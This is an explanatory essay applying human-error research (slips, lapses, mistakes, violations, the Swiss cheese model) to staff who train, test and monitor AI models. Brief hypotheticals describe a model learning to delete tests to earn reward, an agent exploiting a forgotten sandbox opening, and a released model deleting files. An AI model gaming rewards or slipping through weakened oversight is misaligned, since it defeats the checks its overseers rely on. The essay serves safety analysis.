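# Human error among AI developers' staff: slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

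## What human-error research studies and why it bears on AI staff

Human-error research is the study of how competent people who mean no harm cause accidents. It grew out of psychology and ergonomics, the discipline that fits equipment and working conditions to the people who use them. Its best-known cases come from cockpits, nuclear control rooms, railways and hospitals. Researchers classify errors, look for the conditions that cause each kind, and try to explain why most errors go unnoticed while a few end in disaster.

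Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, employ people whose work has some of the same features. AI staff (the employees and contractors who train, test, deploy, monitor or secure a developer's models) operate powerful systems indirectly, through settings, permissions, alarms and sign-offs. For about eighty years, older industries have faced the question of whether skill and careful hiring protect such people from error.

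### What counts as an error

The best-known definition of error comes from the British psychologist James Reason. According to *Error Messages*, Darby's (2014) review of Reason's book *A Life in Error*, an error is any occasion when a planned series of thoughts or actions fails to reach its goal and the failure is not due to chance. A pedestrian who fails to cross the street because space debris falls on him has made no error, since the debris was outside his control. Reason also would not call a golfer's stroke correct if the ball sliced into a tree and reached the green only by a lucky bounce.

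The word "planned" matters too, because an involuntary movement is not an error. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, Reason therefore starts by asking whether the person intended to act at all. If they did, the failure can be in carrying out the plan (slips and lapses) or in the plan itself (mistakes).

Malice falls outside the definition because a saboteur who wrecks a machine has achieved his goal. Someone who deliberately breaks a safety rule to finish a job, without wanting to hurt anybody, is harder to classify. Reason calls this a violation. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, the next chapter of the same book, he explains that the person intends to break the rule but not to cause the harm that occasionally follows. His 1990 classification had also counted sabotage as a violation, according to Read, Shorrock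 and colleagues (2021), whose *State of science* reviews six decades of work on error. The later distinction is more useful for judging what staff vetting can do, because it separates intended from unintended harm.

The definition doesn't depend on how bad the result was. Switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is mildly embarrassing, but the same sort of slip at a reactor's controls can help destroy the reactor. Reason complains that managers, journalists and lawyers tend to assume every disaster was caused by an enormous blunder, when the act was often an ordinary one in a dangerous place.

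Some researchers would drop the term "human error". Read and colleagues trace the dispute to the early 1980s, when David Woods argued for looking behind the error to the design that induced it, and Erik Hollnagel questioned whether human error exists as a distinct phenomenon. Safety writers commonly attribute 50 to 90 per cent of accidents to human failure, depending on the industry, and the US road-safety agency attributes 94 per cent of crashes to the driver. The critics have a point that such figures partly reflect where investigators stopped asking questions. Read and colleagues add that some accidents involve no underlying error, because everyone performs normally while the system as a whole drifts past its safe limits. These objections count against using "human error" as a verdict on an accident, but much less against using it to describe what one person did, and Reason himself warns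 against treating errors as a moral issue.

### From absent-minded acts to disasters

The field's first clear result came from wartime aviation. In 1942 Alphonse Chapanis, a young psychologist with the US Army Air Force, studied the Boeing B-17 bomber, which was involved in too many crash landings. According to Read and colleagues, the switches for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and next to each other, and pilots busy with landing were retracting the wheels when they meant to move the flaps. Chapanis fixed a small rubber wheel to one lever and a wedge to the other. In 1947 Fitts and Jones, who built on his work, wrote that practically all the service's pilots reported making errors with cockpit controls, "regardless of experience or skill". Because this finding relies on the pilots' own reports, it shows that skilled people err but not how often. After designers changed the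 controls, these particular errors virtually disappeared.

Reason's own interest in error began one afternoon in the early 1970s, when he was making tea and the cat arrived, clamouring for food. He opened a tin and flicked a large spoonful into the teapot, as he recalls in *From little slips to big disasters*, a memoir chapter reposted online in 2017. He was struck by how orderly the error had been. Making tea and feeding the cat were both largely automatic routines involving a spoon and a container, and the cat had caught his attention just as he was due to spoon the tea. He had even used the flick of the wrist needed for sticky cat food but not for dry tea leaves.

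He then asked volunteers to keep diaries of such acts. Clark (2007), summarising the studies in her thesis *Inducing Slips of Action*, reports that 35 volunteers recorded 433 incidents in the first study. In the second, 63 volunteers also noted their mental and physical state and their surroundings. Slips happened mostly in familiar places and during well-practised tasks, often when the person had to decide how to proceed. About 40 per cent were what Reason calls strong habit intrusions, in which the person carries out an intact stretch of some other, frequently performed routine instead of the one they intended. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined roughly 1,000 incidents, including some of Reason's and 200 from his own collection, and called this kind of slip a capture error. His example is a driver who means to stop at the fish shop but follows the usual route and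 arrives home without fish.

People could record in the diaries only the slips they noticed, and nobody counted the actions that went right. Clark notes, for instance, that slips peaked just before noon and between five and seven in the evening, which were also the periods of greatest activity, so people may have made more slips only because they were doing more. The diaries are therefore good evidence about the forms slips take and the settings they occur in, but poor evidence about how often actions go wrong.

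Two accidents in the late 1970s extended the study of human error beyond everyday slips: the runway collision at Tenerife in 1977 and the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Investigators had until then looked mainly for faults in equipment. Read and colleagues write that after these disasters, human-error explanations began to supplement the engineering ones. Reason saw his diary slips recurring on a larger scale, and he lists Tenerife among the accidents in which strong habit intrusions played a part. In a plainer case, a Welsh bus driver in 1982 took a double-decker under a low railway bridge on a route he normally drove with a single-decker, and six people died. He told the inquest that it had not been in his mind that he was driving a double-decker.

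The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 did not fit the scheme. The operators were testing a safety device, a generator that would help drive the emergency cooling pumps if the plant lost outside power, for the two or three minutes before the diesel generators took over. Early in the test an operator slipped and let the reactor's power fall too low. Research on absent-mindedness could explain that slip, but not what the crew did next. They could not bring the power back up, yet they carried on, shutting down one safety system after another so that electrical engineers from Moscow could repeat their test. The plan they had received called for one of these steps, disconnecting the emergency core cooling system. They seem not to have understood the physics of the reactor, and Reason judges that the task was beyond their experience and made violations inevitable.

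The operators took each of those later steps deliberately, to finish a safety test. A theory about attention and habit does not cover such acts, so Reason added violations to his classification. This meant considering motives, group pressures and the quality of the rules, which had figured little in the diary work. His later research examined whole organisations and how accidents get through several layers of defence. The Chernobyl pattern appears there too. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, observes that a significant number of accidents arise when operators disable defences, knowingly or not, in pursuit of goals that seem sensible or necessary at the time.

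### What AI staff do that can go wrong

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on far more numerical settings than anyone could choose by hand. A training run is the long automated computation that finds them. Software gives the model examples or tasks, measures how well it did, and adjusts the settings so that it does slightly better next time. Staff decide what goes into the run and then start it, often by editing a configuration file copied from an earlier run.

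In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, the measure is a reward signal, which is a score that a program, another model or a person gives to each attempt. The model makes its attempts inside a training environment, such as a copy of a software project with failing tests to repair. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. If the scoring program checks only that no test fails, a model that deletes the tests gets the full score and learns to delete tests. The engineer who wrote the scoring program has made an error in Reason's sense, although the software ran exactly as she wrote it.

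An evaluation is a test of what a model can or will do. Staff often run evaluations with the model's usual safeguards switched off to find out the worst it can do. To do this safely, they put the model in a sandbox, a computing environment with no route to the internet or the company's other systems. This isolation depends on settings that someone has to configure correctly.

An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files or send messages over many steps without a person approving each one. Staff decide which files, passwords and networks an agent may access, and they monitor what it does. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Monitoring software can scan this text and the agent's actions and raise an alert when something looks wrong. A staff member then reads the alert and decides whether it matters. Much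 of the remaining work is approval. One engineer proposes a change to code or permissions, and a second must agree before it takes effect.

Slips like those in the diary studies could also happen at an AI developer. An engineer who has launched fifty evaluations with network access might launch the fifty-first with the same settings, even though it should have no access. Another might give an agent a password for an afternoon, take a phone call, and forget to withdraw it. A third might close an alert because the last thirty of its kind were false alarms. A reviewer might approve a colleague's change without reading it because the deadline is tonight and the colleague is good. These cases are invented, and they show only that the categories apply, not how often such things happen.

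A sandbox differs from the kitchen in that a forgotten opening does no damage until something inside tries to use it. An ordinary program may never do so, but an agent working hard at a task may well try. The same small slip could therefore have a much larger result, even if the person who made it was no more careless than usual.

### The claim that trusted staff make internal use safe

A developer's employees commonly use its models before the public does, sometimes with fewer restrictions. There is a serious case that this is low risk. A public release gives millions of strangers access to a model, and some of them want help with fraud or worse. Internal users are few, and their employer knows who they are, has checked their backgrounds, can log what they do and can dismiss them. They also understand the models better than almost anyone else, so they should notice odd behaviour early and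 know how to stop it. Many have strong personal reasons to want the technology to be safe. On this view, the danger of a powerful tool comes chiefly from malicious or ignorant users, and a developer employs hardly any of either.

The argument is largely right about malice. Background checks, logs and the threat of dismissal can miss a determined insider, but they plausibly make sabotage rarer than it would be among the general public. Nobody intends an error, however, so examining people's intentions cannot screen it out. It is also unclear whether vetting for loyalty would prevent violations like those at Chernobyl, where the people who broke the rules wanted the test to succeed.

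The claim still appeals to skill, and the early research on that point is mixed. Reason thinks the same situations keep producing the same errors in different people. He cites British railway studies in which a small number of signals accounted for a very large share of the occasions when drivers passed a red light. This suggests badly placed signals more than bad drivers, though the figures would mean less if those signals had more traffic. Medicine is an awkward comparison for anyone who relies on credentials, because hospitals employ trained and mostly well-meaning people, yet Reason puts the share of patients harmed by medical and institutional errors at around 10 per cent. He blames working conditions and does not think the staff unusually fallible.

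He also holds that the best people can make the worst errors, because they try out new techniques at the limits of existing practice and often supervise others while doing several things at once. This is plausible, but it rests on long experience rather than measurement. Skill also brings a risk of slips. A practised person does routine actions without thinking about them, and the slips recorded in the diaries were concentrated in such actions. A beginner who checks every setting against a manual is slow and will make other errors, but is unlikely to make this kind of slip.

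Some evidence suggests that an employer could, in principle, reduce minor slips by hiring people who are less absent-minded. Questionnaire studies in Oxford and Manchester found that people differ widely in how often they make such slips, that their spouses agree with their self-assessments, and that the differences persist for at least 16 months. However, a check on someone's honesty and loyalty does not measure absent-mindedness. Researchers also discredited the older theory that certain people are prone to accidents, as opposed to everyday slips, when they found that membership of the group with the most accidents kept changing.

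The main question is how much skill lowers the error rate in the tasks AI staff perform, and whether it reduces all kinds of error or only those caused by ignorance. Comparisons of more and less experienced people on the same task would help answer this, as would counts of how often professionals err at work relative to their opportunities to err. The claim stands if experts err so rarely, or colleagues catch their errors so quickly, that little harm results. If experts keep making routine errors at a steady rate, a developer that relaxes its safeguards for trusted staff has used evidence about malice to justify removing a protection against error.

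## How slips, lapses, mistakes and violations differ

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer has to release a new version of a model to her colleagues. Earlier, while looking for a fault, she turned off logging, the automatic record of what people ask the model and what it does. She must now pick the right version from a list, turn logging back on, run the safety tests, and get a second engineer's approval. Each step is easy and she has done them all before, but she can still go wrong in about a dozen ways, and training that prevents one may not prevent another. The categories used here to describe these errors come from research on real ones.

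### Four questions about an act

Reason's classification starts from what the person intended. If the engineer's sleeve catches the Enter key and starts the release early, she did not intend to act, so this is an involuntary action and not an error. If she intended to act but the action did not go as planned, the error is a slip or a lapse. Clicking the wrong line in the list is a slip, and forgetting to turn logging back on is a lapse. If she did everything she meant to do but the plan was not good enough, the error is a mistake, such as running the wrong tests in the belief that they are the right ones.

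*The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* gives hospital examples of slips, lapses and mistakes. A doctor who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 makes a slip, and a nurse who delivers a dose late has a lapse. Two other doctors make mistakes, since each does what he set out to do. One knows that patients with kidney disease need a different dose of a certain antibiotic but calculates it with the wrong formula, so he misuses a rule he has. The other, a junior doctor, has no rule to apply and gives the ordinary dose because he doesn't know that kidney disease matters.

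A violation is knowingly breaking a rule, whether or not the person also makes a slip, lapse or mistake. If the engineer releases the model without approval because the reviewer has gone home, that is a violation even if the release goes perfectly. She could also make a slip while doing so and release the wrong version.

### Three levels of performance

Those questions sort errors but don't explain them. Reason based his explanation on the work of Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, whose 1983 paper *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* describes three levels at which people control their actions. Rasmussen's earlier work included designing a control room for a Danish nuclear reactor and studying how technicians traced faults in electronic circuits, according to Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026).

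At the skill-based level, a person forms an intention and the action then runs without conscious control. People ride bicycles this way and can't describe how they do it. At the rule-based level, the person recognises a situation and applies a stored rule of the form "if this, then that". The rule may come from experience, a colleague or a written procedure, and the person can usually state it. People work at the knowledge-based level when no rule fits. They have to set an explicit goal, form a picture of how the system works inside, and compare possible plans by trying them out or thinking them through.

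The engineer may use all three in one afternoon. She types the usual commands while thinking about something else. When a test times out, she applies the rule that a time-out means the server is busy, and reruns it. If the new version does something nobody has seen before, she has to work out why.

Rasmussen thought the shift from rules to reasoning was hard, partly because the same instrument reading can be either a cue for a known response or evidence about what is happening inside the machine. He illustrated this with the Three Mile Island operators' testimony to Congress. One operator said he had interpreted a gauge according to the emergency procedure, which covered only the accidents the plant's designers had anticipated. Another said the crew were still trying to work out which procedure to follow, although nobody had written one for what was happening.

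In 1990 Reason combined these levels with his error types in the generic error-modelling system (GEMS). Slips and lapses belong to the skill-based level. Mistakes, which he had previously treated as one kind of error, divide into rule-based and knowledge-based mistakes. In his later chapter he links skill-based errors with knowing what you are doing, rule-based mistakes with thinking you know, and knowledge-based mistakes with not being sure. He also thinks people strongly prefer to work by pattern and habit, because reasoning takes effort. Someone facing a problem will therefore usually try a familiar rule first, and may keep trying rules well after they stop fitting.

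### How slips and lapses happen

Norman explains slips using schemas, stored packages of knowledge that each control a small range of actions. An intention such as "release the model" activates a set of schemas, and each one runs when the situation is similar enough to its trigger conditions. A practised person therefore only has to specify an action at the highest level and pay attention at the few points where the routine could go more than one way. If their attention is elsewhere at one of those points, the wrong schema can run.

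Norman's driver who forgot the fish made a capture slip, in which a familiar action replaces a similar one that the person intended. Another person in Norman's collection, who had recently been playing cards, counted pages at a copying machine as "8, 9, 10, Jack, Queen, King". The engineer has released the standard version every Monday for a year. Today she means to release the restricted one, but the first few commands are the same, and she types the usual name at the end.

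A description slip can happen without a strong habit, when a person's intention is too vague to distinguish the right object from a similar one. In one of Norman's examples, someone who meant to measure out rice poured cooking oil into the measuring cup, because both were in glass containers on the counter. In another, someone threw a dirty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket, which was in a different room. An engineer thinking only of "the new one near the top" could easily click on a neighbouring version whose name differs by one character.

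Norman found that computers were the main source of another kind of error, the mode error, in which someone does the right thing for a state the machine is not in. One experimental text editor treated typing as text in one mode and as commands in another. Anyone who typed "edit" in command mode deleted the entire manuscript and then lost the ability to undo the deletion. The engineer would make a mode error if she typed a harmless test command into a window connected to the live system.

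Lapses have a different mechanism. A schema can lose its activation before it is triggered, and the person then skips the step it controls. Interruptions are a common cause. Reason describes people who return to a task and misjudge how far they had got. They repeat a step if they underestimate their progress and omit one if they overestimate it. Norman also describes people who think of doing something and later remember having done it. One person thought of asking for more coffee, never asked, and later complained that there was none.

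Logging is especially easy to forget to restore because the engineer turned it off to find a fault, and by the time she should turn it back on, she has found it. *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior* (Bolton, 2017) calls it a post-completion error when someone achieves the main goal and then omits a step that should follow. Nothing about the repaired model reminds her of the logging setting. If a colleague asks her a question at that moment, she may well go straight on to the tests with logging still off.

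Reason expects omissions to be the most frequent errors, because someone can lose a step when making the plan, remembering it, carrying it out or checking progress. Omissions are also hard to notice. Norman points out that people catch a slip by comparing what happened with what they expected, and many catch it almost at once. Someone who has forgotten both the action and the intention has nothing to compare. A colleague who gets the wrong version of the model may complain within minutes, but nobody notices that a log is missing until they need to read it.

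### How mistakes happen

Rule-based mistakes come in three forms, the best known of which is applying a good rule where it doesn't fit. In Reason's example, a family doctor sees a feverish child during a flu epidemic and diagnoses flu when the child has meningitis. The doctor's rule is sensible and usually right. Error researchers call such behaviour "strong but wrong", which the Josie King Foundation's *Types of Errors* explains as behaviour in keeping with past practice rather than present circumstances.

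The University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* reproduces Reason's 1990 list of reasons people misapply a good rule. One is the "first exception", the first occasion on which a rule that has always worked does not. Others are "countersigns" (signs that the rule doesn't apply), information overload, and the strength of a rule that has succeeded many times. All of these could affect how the engineer applies her rule about time-outs. She has rerun stalled tests forty times, and each time the server was busy. On the forty-first, the model has stalled the test by issuing commands without stopping. The error report includes a count of the commands, but it is on the second page, and she reruns the test until it passes.

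People can also learn a bad rule. A technician who rewired a signal box shortly before the Clapham rail disaster had got into the habit of bending old wires back instead of removing them. The engineer might have picked up a colleague's rule that a new version needs only the tests that the previous version failed. This rule saves hours and seems to work, because most new versions fail in the same places as the old ones. The third form is failing to apply a good rule. The engineer may know that a model with new tools needs the full set of tests, but not think of today's small change as a new tool.

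People work at the knowledge-based level when they have no rule for the problem they face. Reason regards errors here as almost unavoidable, since people mostly solve new problems by trial and error. They can hold only a little in conscious thought at a time, and they tend to favour evidence that fits their first idea. Suppose the new version is the first that can start copies of itself. The engineer reasons that if one copy is safe then several must be, so she tests only one. She runs every test correctly, but the result doesn't show what the copies do together.

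Mistakes also tend to last longer than slips. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes Reason as saying that mistakes can go unnoticed for long periods, and that people may still argue about them after they are found. This follows from Norman's account of how people notice slips. When someone carries out a bad plan exactly, the result matches their expectations, at least until the consequences arrive.

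### Four kinds of violation

Reason assigns violations to the same three levels. Routine violations are habits of cutting corners, which he places at the skill-based level. He compares them to the muddy tracks people make across a park when the architect's paths don't go where they want. Routine violations develop where the official procedure is clumsy and nobody punishes a breach or rewards compliance. At the AI developer, the second engineer may approve every release without opening it because everyone on the team does the same.

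An optimising violation serves a personal goal unrelated to the task, such as excitement or showing off. Mariners have sailed unnecessarily close to other ships to demonstrate their handling skills, which contributed to several collisions. An engineer who skips the slow rehearsal of a release to prove that she can complete the release in ten minutes would be committing a similar violation. Reason admits that this is less a separate type than a reminder that people at work have several goals at once.

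Situational violations arise because the job can't be done within the rules. British Rail forbade its shunters to stand between wagons while an engine was pushing them together. But some couplings were so short that a shunter could fasten them only while the buffers were squeezed, which meant standing between the wagons. A number of shunters died each year. For the release, the rule might require approval from one of two named people, but both are on a flight and the release is due in an hour. The engineer borrows a colleague's account and approves the release herself.

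*Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* traces situational violations to the way rulebooks grow. After each accident somebody bans the action that led to it, so fewer actions are permitted, while the job still requires the same ones as before. Situational violations therefore come from rules that specify too much, whereas errors come from too little specification in a person's mind. People who break a rule out of necessity may find that the forbidden way is also easier and make it a habit, which turns a situational violation into a routine one.

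Exceptional violations happen in rare or unfamiliar circumstances, at the knowledge-based level. For example, two people are inspecting an oil pipeline when one jumps into the inspection pit and collapses in poisonous gas. The other has been trained for this situation and knows he should radio for help and stay out, but he jumps in after his colleague and collapses too. This has happened several times, with fatal results. The engineer would commit an exceptional violation if the released model were deleting files at three in the morning and she replaced it with an old version that nobody had tested or approved, because she could think of no other way to stop it.

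A person who violates a rule may be right to do so, because the rule may be a bad one. When the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, the emergency procedure was for the crew to gather in the accommodation block, and most of those who obeyed died. Some divers went against instructions, climbed down to the bottom of the platform and reached a rescue boat. James Reason's classification includes correct violations and also "mispliance", which is mistaken obedience to a bad rule.

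Even an incorrect violation often does no damage by itself. The shunter between the wagons is unharmed as long as he times his movements correctly, but a slip could injure him. Similarly, a release without a second reader can go well many times, but if the engineer picks the wrong version, there is no second reader to catch it.

### Why practice changes the kind of error

Rasmussen matched his three levels to the psychologist Paul Fitts's earlier account of how people learn a skill. Fitts described an early phase in which learners think about what they are doing, a middle phase in which they link situations to responses, and a final phase in which the skill becomes automatic. These phases correspond roughly to knowledge-based, rule-based and skill-based performance, so practice changes the kinds of errors a person is prone to.

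On her first release, the engineer has to work out what each step is for. She may misunderstand the tests, but she is unlikely to type last week's version name out of habit. By the tenth, she has a set of rules and can misapply them. By the fiftieth, she does the routine steps automatically, so she can make capture slips, in which a habit takes over from what she intended, and can lose her place after an interruption. Reason calls absent-mindedness "the penalty we pay for being skilled". *Classification of Human Failure in Chemical Plants* summarises guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which likewise treats slips, lapses and mistakes as errors that experienced and well-trained people make.

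A person who has learned a task can still return to an earlier level. Rasmussen says that the boundary between the skill-based and rule-based levels is "not quite distinct" and depends on attention as well as training. An expert who feels uneasy can slow down and think about each step. A change in the job can also push her back towards reasoning. If the company replaces its release software, some of her habits become useless and others lead to errors. With a new kind of model, she may have hardly more rules that apply than a beginner does.

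The theory explains why practice should create new opportunities for error, but not how often these lead to actual errors. A practised engineer could make far fewer errors in total than a beginner, and use her spare attention to catch those she does make.

### Where the categories break down

Suppose logging has been off since a release. The engineer may have clicked the wrong switch or forgotten the step. She may have followed a colleague's rule that the system restores logging overnight, or reasoned wrongly about how a new logging service worked. She may also have left it off on purpose because it slowed the model down and nobody read the logs. The setting looks the same in every case, so an investigator can't classify the error without knowing what she intended.

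Panko (2008), in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, notes the difficulty of classifying errors from finished work. An auditor who finds a wrong formula in a spreadsheet can hardly tell whether its author was following a rule or reasoning afresh. Rasmussen and Jensen could make such distinctions because they observed experienced technicians as they worked. Norman recorded the slips in his collection immediately, with as much as possible about what the person had been thinking, and still found that many fit more than one category. An AI developer that investigates weeks later relies on the engineer's recollection, and she has an obvious reason to remember forgetting a step rather than choosing to skip it.

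Some acts belong in two categories no matter how much an investigator knows. Reason accepts that failing to follow a procedure can be both an error and a violation, and he coined "misvention" for a deliberate breach that rests on a mistaken judgement, with Chernobyl as his main example. The Clapham technician's habit counts as a bad rule, but it was also a routine violation if he knew of an instruction to remove the old wires. Norman's mode errors are hard to classify for a different reason. He calls them slips, but the person carries out the action she intended and has only misjudged the situation, which sounds much like a rule-based mistake.

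Panko holds that a classification has failed if different people can't apply it to the same cases with the same results. He gives 90 per cent agreement as the usual goal, with 70 per cent perhaps enough for an exploratory study. Judging by published accounts of Reason's scheme, raters using it may not reach that level. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) groups lapses with mistakes as failures of planning, whereas Reason groups them with slips. Bolton finds the distinctions between the kinds of slip in GEMS "fuzzy". The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which is widely used to code accidents, has only two kinds of violation. *Human factor associations with safety events in radiation therapy* describes a violation as routine if others tend to tolerate it and exceptional if it is unusual and leaders do not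 condone it. By that test, borrowing an account to approve a release could be either, depending on whether managers tolerate it.

These disagreements about definitions suggest that two investigators would often classify the same incident differently, but they don't show how often. The broad division between slips, mistakes and violations is probably more reliable than the finer ones, because it depends on fewer guesses about what went on in someone's head.

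Hollnagel's alternative avoids most of the guessing. As Bolton explains, he classified errors by what an observer can see: someone does an action too early, too late or in the wrong order, repeats it, or omits it. Two observers with the same list of steps should find it fairly easy to agree that the engineer omitted the logging step. They would know what happened but not why, and the company needs to know why to stop the next engineer from doing the same.

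### The objection that "human error" explains nothing

Critics of the term "human error", including Woods, Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker, object that people usually apply it after something has gone badly, when they already know which action mattered. No one would have called the same action an error on an ordinary day. On this view, saying that human error caused an accident means only that a person was involved and the result was bad.

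The critics also think the label does harm because it suggests the wrong response. *Perspectives on Human Error* says that people who see an unreliable individual as the cause usually want to remove that individual, retrain the others, tell everyone to try harder, and add rules and automation. In a chapter reposted online in 2020, Cook and Woods focus instead on what they call the blunt end of a system, meaning the managers, designers, suppliers and regulators who determine the resources and constraints of the people doing the work.

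Hospitals in Hong Kong must look for the root causes of serious incidents. *Our first review* found that about 46 per cent of the causes they identified concerned staff behaviour, such as violations, lack of vigilance and lapses of concentration. Some reports identified no other causes. The reviewers considered such findings superficial, since they show only that people are imperfect. An AI developer could likewise close an inquiry by recording that an engineer forgot to re-enable logging and sending her on a course, but logging would still depend on someone remembering to turn it back on.

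Reason (1995) replies in *Understanding adverse events* that the categories are useful because different types of error have different mechanisms, occur in different parts of an organisation, and need different methods of managing risk. If the engineer forgot to turn the logging back on, a switch that turns itself back on after an hour might help, but a lecture on why logs matter probably would not, since she already knew. If she believed that the system restored it overnight, she needs correct information. If she left it off because it made the model too slow to use, a reminder won't help, and somebody should make logging faster.

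Some evidence suggests that the types behave differently. Panko reports a study in which Carl Martin Allwood observed students solving mathematical problems and recorded 327 errors. About six in ten were errors of execution, such as a wrong calculation, and the students spontaneously caught 83 per cent of those. They caught 48 per cent of errors in the method of solution and 25 per cent of higher-level mathematical errors. Skipped steps were only 9 per cent of all the errors, but the students caught none of them, so they made up 29 per cent of the errors in the final answers. Counting the errors without sorting them would not have revealed this. However, students solving mathematical problems differ greatly from engineers releasing software, and Allwood's categories only partly match Reason's.

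The objection is fair when investigators only label an error. Those who use the categories to find out what to change are closer to the critics than their terms suggest, because the change they find may be to the design, such as a switch that resets itself.

Sorting errors by type also helps to predict what a second person's approval can do. Panko and Halverson watched students build spreadsheets in teams and found that some errors persisted because the team ignored a member who had pointed them out. They named these Cassandra errors, after the prophetess whom nobody believed. Groups were poor at reducing them, but good at reducing errors that are obvious once someone mentions them. A second engineer who actually reads the release should therefore be able to get a wrong version name corrected in seconds, but if she doubts that testing one copy of the model is enough, she would first have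 to convince her colleagues.

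## How accidents pass through several layers of defence

AI developers usually have several protections between an error and its consequences. A second engineer approves the change, the new version of the model must pass safety tests, and monitoring software checks what the model does once colleagues start using it. Nuclear plants, airlines and hospitals also use several layers of protection, yet they still have accidents. In his best-known work, Reason tries to explain how these accidents happen.

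### The Swiss cheese model

The model began on a paper napkin in a pub in 1987, when John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, was staying with Reason. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020) tell the story in *Good and bad reasons*, which traces the model's history and defends it against its critics. Wreathall drew a row of overlapping planes, and Reason put holes in them. The planes came from the nuclear industry's principle of defence in depth, which means backing up each protection with others. The holes fitted an idea Reason owed to two years at medical school. He compared an organisation's hidden weaknesses to germs that live in a body without making it ill until something else also goes wrong.

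In Reason's 1990 book *Human Error*, the layers stood for senior decision-makers, line managers, working conditions, the work itself and, last, the defences. Rob Lee, who ran Australia's air-safety investigation bureau, later proposed the comparison with Swiss cheese. Reason adopted it in 2000 for a simpler version of the model, aimed at doctors, in which every slice is a defence.

That version appeared in the *British Medical Journal*. The defences in *Human error* (Reason, 2000) include alarms and automatic shutdowns, people such as anaesthetists and pilots, and written procedures. All of them have weaknesses, which open, close and move about, unlike the holes in a real cheese. For example, a reviewer who is careful at ten in the morning may be exhausted by six. One hole rarely does harm because the next slice stops the error, but an accident can happen when the holes in many slices briefly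 line up.

AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US agency for healthcare quality, uses surgery on the wrong side of the body as its example. One layer of defence is the convention for labelling left and right on scans. Another is the rule that the surgeon signs the correct site when first meeting the patient, and a third is a check of the record and the mark in the operating room.

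Holes arise from active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, and they include all the slips, lapses, mistakes and violations described earlier. They usually weaken a defence immediately but briefly. Latent conditions come from the decisions of designers, managers and people who write procedures, and they can go unnoticed for years. Some make errors more likely, as understaffing does, while others leave a lasting weakness in a defence, such as an alarm that nobody trusts. Reason originally called them latent errors but changed the name on Wreathall's advice, because a decision can leave a weakness without having been wrong.

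The engineer who launches a fifty-first evaluation with the same network access as the previous fifty commits an active failure. Suppose a manager had told staff months earlier to set up each new evaluation by copying the settings of the last one, which saves everybody an hour. The decision was sensible, but it is also a latent condition, because any unsafe setting is now copied into later evaluations by default.

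Reason argues that organisations can find and fix latent conditions in advance, whereas they can hardly foresee the form of the next active failure. He compares active failures to mosquitoes, which people can swat one at a time or deal with by draining the swamp. The argument is persuasive in the example, where anyone could have questioned the copying rule without predicting the engineer or the day, which nobody could have done. It is less persuasive for a company with thousands of default settings, most of which will never matter. Reason himself wrote in 1997 that attention might have shifted too far towards causes remote from the accident in time and place.

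An accident can happen without an active failure by the people at the controls. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, gives the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia as examples. No unsafe act by either crew contributed, and both accidents resulted from decisions that managers made before launch.

### Blaming the person or examining the system

Reason contrasts two ways of responding to an accident. Under the person approach, managers blame whoever was nearest and try to correct or punish them, the response that critics of the term "human error" object to. Under the system approach, they expect errors even in the best organisations and ask why the defences failed. Reason says people prefer the person approach because blaming an individual is more satisfying than blaming an institution, and because it suits managers who would like the institution to avoid blame.

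An AI developer that relies on the quality of its staff for safety is taking the person approach, which treats safety as a matter of character. An employer that credits its safety record to good people, like one that blames its accidents on bad people, may not look closely at its defences.

Reason cites an estimate that about 90 per cent of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were blameless. That figure depends heavily on who judged them, but if it is even roughly right, punishment is the wrong response to most lapses. People who expect punishment also hide their errors, so the organisation doesn't learn where its weaknesses are. Reason believes that the complete lack of a reporting culture in the Soviet Union contributed crucially to Chernobyl. He wants a "just culture" rather than an amnesty for everything, with everyone understanding where the line falls between blameless and blameworthy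 acts.

Investigators can also take the system approach too far. Larouzee and Le Coze quote a 2004 warning by Young and colleagues that an inquiry based on Reason's model can become a "witch-hunt for the latent offenders" when the main cause was an ordinary error by the person at the controls.

### Why counting layers misleads

Adding slices, or layers of defence, should make an accident less likely if the layers are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the next no more likely. Suppose, with figures chosen only for illustration, that every job contains one dangerous error and that each of three layers misses 1 error in 20. The chance that three independent layers all miss the error is 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20, or 1 in 8,000.

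Suppose that in 1 job in 100 a shared false belief disables all three layers. Every error gets through in those jobs, and 1 in 8,000 gets through in the rest. The overall rate is 1/100 + (99/100 × 1/8,000), or about 1 in 99, so some 80 times as many errors get through as before. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when a single fault or belief disables several protections at once.

| Number of layers | Errors that get through independent layers | Errors that get through if a shared belief disables every layer in 1 job in 100 |
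|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 17 |
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 80 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 99 |
| 4 | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 100 |

Adding a fourth layer cuts the rate by a factor of twenty if the layers are independent, but barely lowers it with the shared belief, because no number of such layers can bring the rate below 1 in 100. Making the false belief half as common would help far more, lowering the rate with three layers to about 1 in 195.

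A company could easily overlook the problem if it tested each layer separately. It would find a miss rate of about 1 in 17 for each layer, close to the 1 in 20 it expected, and would multiply the three rates to predict that 1 error in 4,700 gets through. Separate tests would not reveal that the third layer misses about four in five of the errors that have already passed the other two.

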